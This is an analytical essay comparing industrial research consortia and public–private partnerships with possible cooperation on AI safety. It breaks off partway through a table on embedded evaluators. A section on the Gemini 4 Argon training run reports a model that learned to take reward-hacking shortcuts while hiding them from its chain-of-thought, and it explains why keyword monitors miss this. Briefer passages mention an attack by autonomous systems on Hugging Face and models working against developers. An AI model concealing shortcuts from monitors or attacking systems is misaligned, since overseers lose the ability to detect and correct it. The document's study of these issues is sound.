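In 1987, fourteen American chip makers began to set up a far more formal arrangement: SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a consortium meant to improve how American firms made chips. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, trace its structure partly to Japan's joint research projects of the late 1970s on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting far more circuits on one chip. People in both countries believed the projects had greatly advanced Japanese chip makers' technical skill, and the Americans were losing market share to those companies.

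SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Department of Defense. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and that members lent the consortium about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members could do whatever research they liked on their own.

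Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons firms might join such an arrangement. They might want to commit each other to research that also benefits competitors, which each firm would otherwise leave to somebody else. Membership should then raise their total research spending. Or they might want to avoid paying fourteen times for the same experiment, which should lower it.

Irwin and Klenow compared consortium members with non-members in a sample of 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each firm's usual level of research, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales, depending on the method and period. They estimated the total drop at roughly $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending, and concluded that members were mostly saving money by sharing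 research. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

This result is weaker than it looks. The sample included only six of the fourteen members, and a dozen of its 71 firms did not make semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang reexamined the data, they found that the published article had swapped two sets of results and reported one estimate that was about a hundred times too large. After they added 46 firms and five more years of data, most of their estimates still pointed to lower research spending among members, but with wide margins of error.

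Flamm and Wang also objected to inferring SEMATECH members' motives from their spending. Two companies might each need to complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. If they split the cost of those projects, each may go ahead with a product it would otherwise have dropped, and total research could rise. The only conclusion Flamm and Wang considered certain was that many members must have found SEMATECH worth the money, since they kept paying for it, and paid more than before, when the federal subsidy ended in 1996.

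Three companies left SEMATECH, the U.S. chip makers' research consortium, in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. Its spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. The chip makers had in effect gone back to a user–producer relationship with their suppliers. Rivals apparently found it easier to pay jointly for better suppliers than to work together on their own methods. AI developers could likewise pool money for evaluators or for tools that examine a model's internal workings, and keep their training methods to themselves.

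Avoiding duplicate experiments saves a chip maker money, but in safety research a second team that repeats a test may discover that the first one got it wrong. If a shared programme allowed every developer to cut its own safety staff, the world might end up with the same amount of safety knowledge and more spending on capabilities. A safety consortium would therefore have reason to ask members to maintain a minimum of in-house safety research, although SEMATECH had no comparable requirement.

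### Which Japanese consortia worked

Evidence from a single consortium cannot establish which features make consortia succeed. The OECD's comparison of Norwegian firms cannot establish this either, because it does not separate partnerships between rivals from other partnerships.

In 2002 Branstetter and Sakakibara published a much better test, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* They gathered records of nearly every research project that companies ran jointly with Japanese government support from 1980 to 1992, and had usable data on about 145. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each project's goals to patent categories. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the patents that members took out in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined.

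Consortium members' advantage over outsiders looked large in the simpler comparisons, partly because strong research firms are more likely to join. It fell to around 5 per cent in a stricter test that allowed for permanent differences between firms. The test measured the advantage in American patents, which Japanese firms seek mainly for their more promising ideas.

Members' lead over outsiders in patenting shrank from about the fourth to the eighth year, when a typical consortium was coming to an end, and then grew sharply. Before 1990 the government assigned many of the patents from joint research to the consortium itself, which gave firms a reason to hold back good ideas until the project was over. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that firms did this, although the firms may simply have needed a few years to build on what they had learned. A safety consortium that insisted on owning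 its members' results could also lead them to hold back ideas.

To explain why some consortia did better than others, the researchers measured members' technical similarity and market overlap, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged technical similarity by comparing the fields in which firms held patents, and market overlap by counting how many of 591 product markets the firms shared. One set of estimates implies that an increase of one standard deviation in technical similarity (0.21) went with about 14 per cent more patents in the targeted field, while the same increase in market overlap (0.17) went with about 8 per cent fewer.

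The result for technical similarity was consistent in every version of the analysis. The result for market overlap was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the most demanding version, and it changed direction in a smaller sample for which the researchers had managers' own descriptions of the projects. In that sample, members did clearly better when the research was more basic. A central laboratory and tight management made no detectable difference. Budget size mattered little, which Branstetter and Sakakibara interpret as a sign that design matters more than money, though they admit their spending data were poor.

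The study's main weakness as a guide to AI safety consortia is that few of the consortia it covers resemble an alliance of three companies selling rival chatbots. Japanese officials often chose firms that were not direct competitors, and the average market overlap was only 0.17.

### How safety research compares

The steel, chip and Japanese cases suggest that joint research suits companies that can use one another's results, do not compete too directly over them, study fairly basic questions and contribute on similar terms.

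Frontier developers can easily use one another's results because they train similar models with similar methods. A flaw in one company's training is therefore likely to occur in another's. Members of a frontier alliance would probably be more technically similar than members of most Japanese consortia were.

Frontier AI developers would also score high on market overlap, because they compete for the same customers and the same small group of researchers. This need not rule out joint research, partly because the Japanese evidence on overlap is weak and partly because what matters is the value of the particular finding. Steel minimills sold nearly identical products and still traded know-how, because most of what they traded was worth little to one firm alone.

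Some safety research, such as the study of how a model represents a lie, is basic in the sense that nobody sells its findings as a product. Other work is closer to the product, such as developing the filters that determine which requests a model refuses. A consortium that followed the Japanese evidence would begin with basic research, even though developers might want help with filters sooner.

Similar contributions are hard to arrange. SEMATECH charged members 1 per cent of sales, but with a minimum and a maximum, so a company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent and one with $3 billion only half of 1 per cent. Small firms complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. For AI developers, money is easier to arrange than the contributions that matter: access to unreleased models, computing time and frank accounts of what went wrong. There is no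 agreed way to compare these. The leading developer may also believe that it has nothing to learn from the others. Quanex also said this about other minimills, though some of them disputed it.

### Is safety research precompetitive?

Precompetitive research is work that rivals do together because it does not decide who wins in the market. Safety research seems a natural example because each company has a stake in the others' safety. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers may lose confidence in all such models, and governments may restrict every developer.

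Von Hippel likewise suggested that chemical companies might gain by telling competitors about hazards such as dioxin, although he collected no data on this. His model can be extended to cover such cases by adding a term *h*, which is what a company gains because its rival, having received the safety know-how, is less likely to have an accident. A company that shares receives *h* whether or not its rival shares in return, so if *h* is greater than Δ*R*, sharing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the minor improvement in the table and an *h* of 5, if the rival shares, a company gets 25 by sharing and 24 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the company gets 15 by sharing and 14 by withholding. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody needs to detect or punish cheats.

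The counterargument is that *h* can be small and Δ*R* large. Accidents do not always hurt a whole industry. After a moderate failure at one company, customers may move to a competitor, which would make *h* negative for that competitor. A developer that considers serious accidents unlikely will also estimate *h* as close to zero.

Safety techniques often also improve products. Safety researchers helped develop the practice of training models on human preferences, which turned language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes the model safer and its code worth paying for. Even safety work with no direct effect on the product can help a company's reputation with banks, hospitals and governments, which worry about what a model might do with their data.

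"Precompetitive" therefore describes only some findings in the field. A warning that a certain training error makes models hide their behaviour has a large *h* and a small Δ*R*, because it helps rivals avoid the error without showing them how to build anything. A filter that blocks dangerous requests and rarely annoys ordinary users has a large Δ*R*, because customers notice the difference. A consortium could classify projects this way before starting them, but members will disagree about borderline cases, and any member can exaggerate the commercial value of work it would rather not share.

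### What developers already do together

In July 2025, employees of the rival developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper about the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It argued that people can catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, warned that some training methods could make it less informative, and urged developers to measure whether it stays readable. The paper was a joint statement of opinion and did not require any company to share a model or an unpublished result. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by testing each other's models.

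Developers have also pooled money for safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund started the same year with a little over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, and makes grants to outside researchers. The Forum announced a new group of recipients in December 2025. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and partners offered $10 million for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact.

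These grants resemble SEMATECH's later years, when competitors paid third parties to work on problems they had in common. They avoid most issues of trust because no company has to reveal anything to another. They are also small. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year in late-1980s dollars, though its members were much poorer than today's AI companies. The Japanese results suggest that a modest budget does little harm to a well-designed consortium, but the firms involved did the research themselves and could learn from each other. Competitors that only fund research learn little beyond what the recipients publish.

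Companies also publish their own mistakes, as Google did recently. Economists would expect little of this from a firm in close competition, because publishing a failed experiment helps rivals avoid the same mistake and may embarrass the firm.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

A model in training receives a score for each task, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For instance, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is often easy to catch because the plan appears in the model's written reasoning.

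*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

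These percentages are easier to understand as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, and that the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the real number. It would have mentioned 89 of them and left 11 unmentioned. By the end of training, it would have taken 126 shortcuts in the same number of tasks and mentioned 80, so the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled to 46. Somebody who tracked only the model's choice of words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

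The counts also show that the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, and nearly as many as before. The steep fall in hacking vocabulary must therefore be partly due to the model describing the same behaviour more briefly or in blander terms. A monitor that looks for particular words would fail sooner than one that follows what the model is doing.

In a similar Google run without the accidental penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was also small and was not part of training any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold in a larger run.

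The danger was already known. Researchers at OpenAI had reported in March 2025 that a model under deliberate pressure of this kind learned to hide its intentions, and authors from several companies repeated the warning in their paper that summer. Google added a measurement of the effect and an example of how it can happen by mistake at a company that knows about the problem. Dragan and Popa used the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

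### What a consortium would add to open publication

Google's account reached every developer at once, including those that publish nothing in return, without a contract or a membership fee. Open publication of this kind is hard to improve on for a finding with a large *h* and a small Δ*R*. A consortium that kept such warnings for its members would leave outsiders more likely to have the accident everyone fears. SEMATECH originally made equipment suppliers wait a year before selling the products of its research to non-members, but dropped the rule in 1991 after non-members and the suppliers protested. A safety research consortium would have even less reason to impose such a delay.

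Open publication has a precedent in nineteenth-century England. The economist Robert Allen found that ironmakers in the Cleveland district published the designs and performance of their furnaces between 1850 and 1875. Over the same period, the industry built taller furnaces, used hotter air and needed less fuel. Allen called this sharing "collective invention" but could not fully explain why firms would help their competitors. Von Hippel suspected that the ironmakers published only part of what they knew, and traded the valuable part privately or held it back until it was no longer secret. Historians working from published records could not detect this.

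The same doubt applies to AI companies. Readers can see the mistakes that Google chose to describe, but not how many others it made. Before anyone knows which company will look bad, members of a consortium could agree to report every training error of a certain type. The agreement would be difficult to enforce, but a company that didn't report an error would at least be breaking a promise, and staff who knew about the error could point to the rule.

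A consortium could also help members share know-how that doesn't fit in a report. A rival that wants to avoid Google's mistake needs to know how the penalty reached the reasoning and what kind of check would have caught it. The quickest way to find out is to ask an engineer who works on a similar training system. The steelmakers' engineers could ask each other such questions because their managers had set general guidelines and otherwise left the decision to them. An engineer at an AI company who did the same might break a confidentiality agreement. A short list of subjects that members' staff may discuss freely, such as training errors and monitoring failures, would cost almost nothing and might do more good than a joint laboratory.

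Developers also lack shared measurements. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist. Even when each company publishes careful results about its own models, readers may be unable to compare them.

The case for full joint research is strongest for questions that no company will pay to answer alone. Von Hippel thought that formal research agreements make sense when the knowledge does not exist yet and no firm finds it worthwhile to develop the pieces separately. Google's accident leaves one such question open, which is how much the effect grows with model size and training length. To answer it, somebody would have to train several large models badly on purpose, which is expensive and produces nothing to sell. Three or four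 developers could split the runs, use the same measurements and publish the results together. Each would pay for a fraction of the work, and they would also learn whether the effect is the same in different companies' models.

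## Universities and government institutes as partners

Governments usually pay universities and public laboratories to do research that no company will fund, such as the experiment needed after Google's accident, so these institutions are obvious partners for a safety consortium. Older evidence suggests that they help firms, though seldom by handing over finished discoveries. In frontier AI, however, companies own what these institutions need to study, a problem that most public laboratories did not have in the 1990s.

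### What firms get from public research

According to the OECD, universities and government-funded institutes do much of a country's general research and also provide firms with methods, instruments and skilled people. Some countries also have bridging institutions to link public laboratories more closely to industry.

Firms were willing to pay universities for research and teaching. Thirteen leading Dutch universities earned $248 million from such contracts in 1989 and $545 million in 1992. The OECD describes this as almost a doubling, although its table shows a 2.2-fold increase. Exchange rates may explain part of the rise, since the figures are in dollars, but contract work also grew from 12.2 to 17.4 per cent of the universities' total income. In Britain, scientists at large research-based companies wrote between a quarter and a third of their papers with someone at a university or public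 institute.

Firms' own ratings give a very different impression. A European survey in the early 1990s asked manufacturers which sources of information mattered for their innovations. These are some of the ratings for makers of computers and office machinery:

| Source of information | Rating |
|---|---|
| Clients and customers | 70.1 |
| The firm itself | 69.3 |
| Conferences, meetings and journals | 45.2 |
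| Competitors | 43.6 |
| Universities | 9.9 |
| Technical institutes | 6.7 |
| Government laboratories | 4.8 |

The OECD does not explain the scale, so the order is more informative than the exact numbers. European chemical firms also ranked public research last. In a 1994 survey of innovating firms in Australia, about 2 per cent called higher education a very significant or crucial source of ideas, and 48 per cent said the same of customers.

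The OECD concluded that the public contribution is mostly indirect. Discoveries take years to become products, firms have to adapt them, and most products draw on several sources. A manager who gets an idea from a new recruit may not credit the university where the recruit learned it. Academics probably also deserve some of the credit for the high rating of conferences and journals, since they give many of the talks and write many of the papers.

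Universities' direct contribution varies by field. They held 18 per cent of the American genetic engineering patents that the OECD examined, but less than 1 per cent of those in computers and data processing. In modern AI, their contribution has been indirect. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a large neural network could recognise objects in photographs much better than older methods. Anybody could read their paper, but Google still bought their small company the next year, largely to hire them. A consortium that judged its universities by how many of their findings developers adopt would miss what they contribute through their researchers.

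Public institutions can also be poorly matched to the firms around them. Austria found that its research institutes worked mainly for the public sector and were of little practical use to companies. Dutch firms valued universities as research partners but saw little direct effect on their products. Germany and the Netherlands tried to remedy this with bridging institutions, though the OECD offers no evidence on how well they worked.

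### Open science and private research

Universities and companies reward research differently. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that science and technology differ mainly in the rules researchers work under. An academic builds a reputation by being the first to publish a result, while a company makes money from a result for as long as its competitors don't have it. A chemist would therefore publish the result of an experiment at a university but keep the same result secret at a company.

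Dasgupta and David did not think academics were naturally generous. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists have good reason to hide unfinished work from their rivals. But they thought private research depended on open science, and worried that governments might damage open science by pushing universities to serve industry. The rise in Dutch contract income, which the OECD treated as a sign of stronger links, could also be a sign of this damage.

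David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 American life scientists for *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997). About a fifth had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and those with industry ties were more likely to have done so. Patent applications were the most common reason. Nearly a third of those who had delayed wanted to protect their scientific lead, and a similar share wanted to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The survey cannot show that industry ties caused the delays, because research with commercial potential attracts companies and encourages secrecy even without them.

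Safety researchers are supposed to find unwelcome results. A university group that discovers a flaw in a developer's model will want to publish it, and its doctoral students may need the paper to find a job. The developer will want time to fix the flaw and may prefer to keep it secret. A fixed review period of perhaps 60 or 90 days would allow time to fix the flaw and remove trade secrets from the paper. After that, the group should be free to publish even if the developer objects. A few findings would still help attackers after such a delay, and these need separate rules because the concern is not commercial secrecy.

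### Access and skill

Publishing a result does not guarantee that another organisation can use it. The usual explanation comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mostly on what an organisation's staff already know. A firm's own research therefore helps it understand other organisations' research, as well as producing results.

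Cohen and Levinthal had put the idea into a formula the year before. With slightly different symbols, it is

*K* = *M* + *γ*(*θC* + *P*)

*K* is the knowledge an organisation gains, and *M* is the part that comes from its own research. *C* is the knowledge other companies produce, *θ* is the share of it they let out, and *P* is public knowledge. *γ* is absorptive capacity, which ranges from 0 to 1.

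To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a university laboratory's own research is worth 5, public knowledge is worth 20 and the AI companies' knowledge is worth 100. The companies at first share nothing, then share 30 per cent of their knowledge.

| Laboratory | Companies share nothing | Companies share 30 per cent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (*γ* = 0.5) | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Unskilled (*γ* = 0.1) | 7 | 10 | 3 |

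The same access is worth five times as much to the skilled laboratory. Skill is also of limited use without access, because the laboratory can then absorb only public knowledge. A scheme that provides only one of them may therefore achieve little. A government institute that receives an unreleased model but cannot pay enough to hire good engineers would be in the same position as the unskilled laboratory.

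Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms that absorb knowledge from outside, and the OECD wanted governments to improve firms' ability to find and adapt technology. In frontier AI, however, the public partners often need to catch up with firms. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

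How much outsiders can learn depends on the kind of access they get. Anybody who can send questions to a model can test how it behaves, including what it refuses to do. Someone who can retrain it can also find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can look for signs of deception that never appear in its answers. To find out how a fault arose, as with Google's misplaced penalty, they would need records of the training or the means to repeat it. Companies are most reluctant to provide this last kind of access because it reveals how they build their products.

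Universities can do a lot without the companies' help. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so academics can examine these models however they like. Much of the academic research on models' inner workings relies on them. But the results may not hold for the newest models, and only someone with access to both the published models and the newest ones can check.

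Several schemes are meant to close the gap in computing power. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, to which government agencies and companies contributed computing time, data and access to models. Britain's equivalent includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised chips. Companies have run smaller schemes. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, which pays for many queries but not for training a large model with deliberate flaws.

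### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the closest thing to a bridging institution in AI safety. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to prevent harm when they do not. The project began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists backers including Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

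Besides money, the project would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the news site DIGIT. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also mentions continuing advice from the institute's own scientists. By Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, this combination is sensible because the advice can help researchers make better use of the computers. But the credits only pay for computing time, and do not let anyone examine a company's unreleased model.

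In February 2026 OpenAI promised about £5.6 million to the UK's AI Alignment Project, and Microsoft added further support. This brought the project's funding to more than £27 million, and it already supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). If all the money went to those 60 projects, each would get about £450,000 on average, enough to employ a few researchers for a couple of years.

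OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, and one of its board members, Zico Kolter, was on the project's advisory board at the launch. The institute also tests models made by some of the companies that pay for its grants. Pooling the money reduces the conflict of interest, because an academic who criticises OpenAI's models does not have to ask OpenAI for the next grant. The arrangement would be harder to defend if two or three developers supplied most of the fund, since the institute might then hesitate to annoy them.

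Uncertain funding is a more immediate problem. In March 2026, AISI's *Our priority research areas* said that applications would probably reopen that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily keep a team together when funding is this uncertain, and if the team breaks up, the university loses its tacit knowledge, quite possibly to a developer.

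### CAISI's agreements and the NIST consortium

CAISI, the American government institute, has obtained the access that most universities lack. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms, which let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the developers. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department to which CAISI belonged.) Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can find capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow classified testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

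NIST wrote that these agreements would lead to voluntary product improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A developer that signs such an agreement has to consider what the next secretary might want from it.

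Members of a much broader partnership had already had this experience. In February 2024 NIST brought more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium attached to CAISI's predecessor, to work on guidelines and tests for AI safety. Its mix of members made it look more like an innovation system than anything else in the field. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its research agreement with members, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Organisations that had joined to work on safety had to decide whether to stay.

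Outsiders can't easily tell how much the consortium still does. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In September, President Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace the term "artificial intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

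The White House has become more directly involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

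The rules for testing have also become less open. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president, on behalf of a group of advocacy organisations, to release it. The framework was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that month.

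The companies have seen the framework, but the public has not. Universities and independent evaluators cannot suggest what is missing from rules they have never read, so the government loses much of the help they could give. Keeping a test secret can stop companies from training their models to pass it, but that reason does not apply to a framework they have already seen. Secrecy might also keep a foreign rival from learning what American officials fear, which could justify withholding particular tests but hardly the whole framework.

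### The government as customer and opponent

Innovation economists usually describe government as a supporter of firms, or as an expert customer like the Danish ministry whose specialists advised the buyers of wastewater plants. In frontier AI, the same government may fund research, buy the product, regulate the company and consider it a threat. These roles can quickly come into conflict, as they did in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

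Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

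Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude was a security risk, and agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

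On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample for a forecast, and the September ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

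The Pentagon also had trouble trusting its supplier, because an army that relies on a model cannot easily check what the supplier might change or refuse during a war. Williamson worried about this sort of dependence. An ordinary customer in that position would look for another supplier. Unlike Lundvall's Danish buyers, the Pentagon could also declare Anthropic a security risk and keep Claude out of work that other contractors do on its systems.

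The dispute was about contract terms, not safety tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has affected what Anthropic shows government testers. It still gives every developer a reason to be careful about sharing information with those testers. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. A frank account of how a model evaded its controls would help those evaluators design a better test, but it would also help an official who wanted to label the company a security risk or a regulator preparing a case against it.

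Even so, Anthropic kept cooperating with the government. Four days after it lost in the appeals court, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Signing it is weak evidence of trust, because a company that has just lost to the government in court has good reason not to be the only one that refuses. Still, Anthropic may have trusted other parts of the government more than the Pentagon.

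American aviation offers one way to deal with a government that has several roles. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to send these reports to NASA, which removes the names before it passes on the lessons. The FAA agreed not to use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases such as accidents and crimes.

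A government AI institute could work under a similar rule, ideally one written into law, that kept its test results from officials who award contracts or punish companies. CAISI's closer ties to the White House would make such a rule less credible. The British institute is in a better position because it is not a regulator, although it belongs to a department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

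The rule would need an exception for serious and immediate danger, which would be hard to write. If the exception is too narrow, the people who know most about a dangerous model cannot warn the officials who could stop its release, but if it is too broad, developers will assume that anything they reveal may be used against them.

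## Staff exchange and outside researchers inside companies

Rules on how officials may use test results cover only written information. An engineer who has spent months on a model also knows which results to doubt and which colleague to ask about them, and takes that knowledge to the next job. Innovation economists therefore treat the movement of people between organisations as a distinct knowledge flow. People who move also bring the technical language that Lundvall thought partners must otherwise spend time and money developing.

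The OECD concluded that firms innovate more where technical staff move around a lot, although it admitted that its measures were much less robust than figures on research spending. The Nordic countries have some of the best data, because their official registers link people to their employers. In 1992 Norway's research institutes lost about 6 per cent of their staff and recruited 11 per cent. They hired 71 researchers from business and lost 95 to it. Since the institutes still grew overall, their other recruits presumably came from universities and elsewhere in the public sector. Although an institute director would probably see the 95 departures as a loss, an innovation economist would see them as a way for public research to reach firms.

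These counts leave out much of what matters to the theory. A researcher who moves into sales counts as much as one who takes over a laboratory, and nobody records whether the new employer used what the person knew. The counts also omit visits and friendships between researchers at different laboratories. High mobility may even be a bad sign if teams are breaking up before they finish their work.

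### Job moves and secondments in AI

Researchers have moved between frontier developers from the start. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, moved there in 2024. California law makes such moves easier because the state's courts refuse to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) reports that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than people elsewhere, so the law cannot fully explain the difference.

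An engineer who changes companies can make the new employer's models safer without revealing the old employer's secrets. An engineer who had seen Google's misplaced penalty, for example, would probably check the new employer's training code for the same mistake, and could do so without describing Google's system. But nobody plans these transfers. The company that loses the engineer gets nothing in return, and the knowledge tends to go to the company that pays most, which may not be the one that needs it.

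In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed period. Secondments are easier to plan, and the person brings back what they learned. More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff were on loan from its members. The British AI institute has recruited people outright, including Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist.

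Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, American agencies can borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits, but not from companies. CAISI could borrow a professor, but not an engineer from OpenAI. This restriction makes sense for testing models, since the engineer would be examining either a competitor's model or the employer's own. It makes less sense for developing tools that every tester needs, such as software for searching thousands of transcripts. A consortium could limit its secondments to developing such tools.

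### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 two developers began letting people employed elsewhere work on their premises. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models from outside the companies, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that such tests come too late. It cited an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem behind the attack had arisen during development, long before any test of the finished model.

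The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and promised that Anthropic would do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR access to internal tools and systems at roughly the level of its own risk-assessment team. They also received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting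 firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

| Evaluator | Subject | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools and systems | No veto, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
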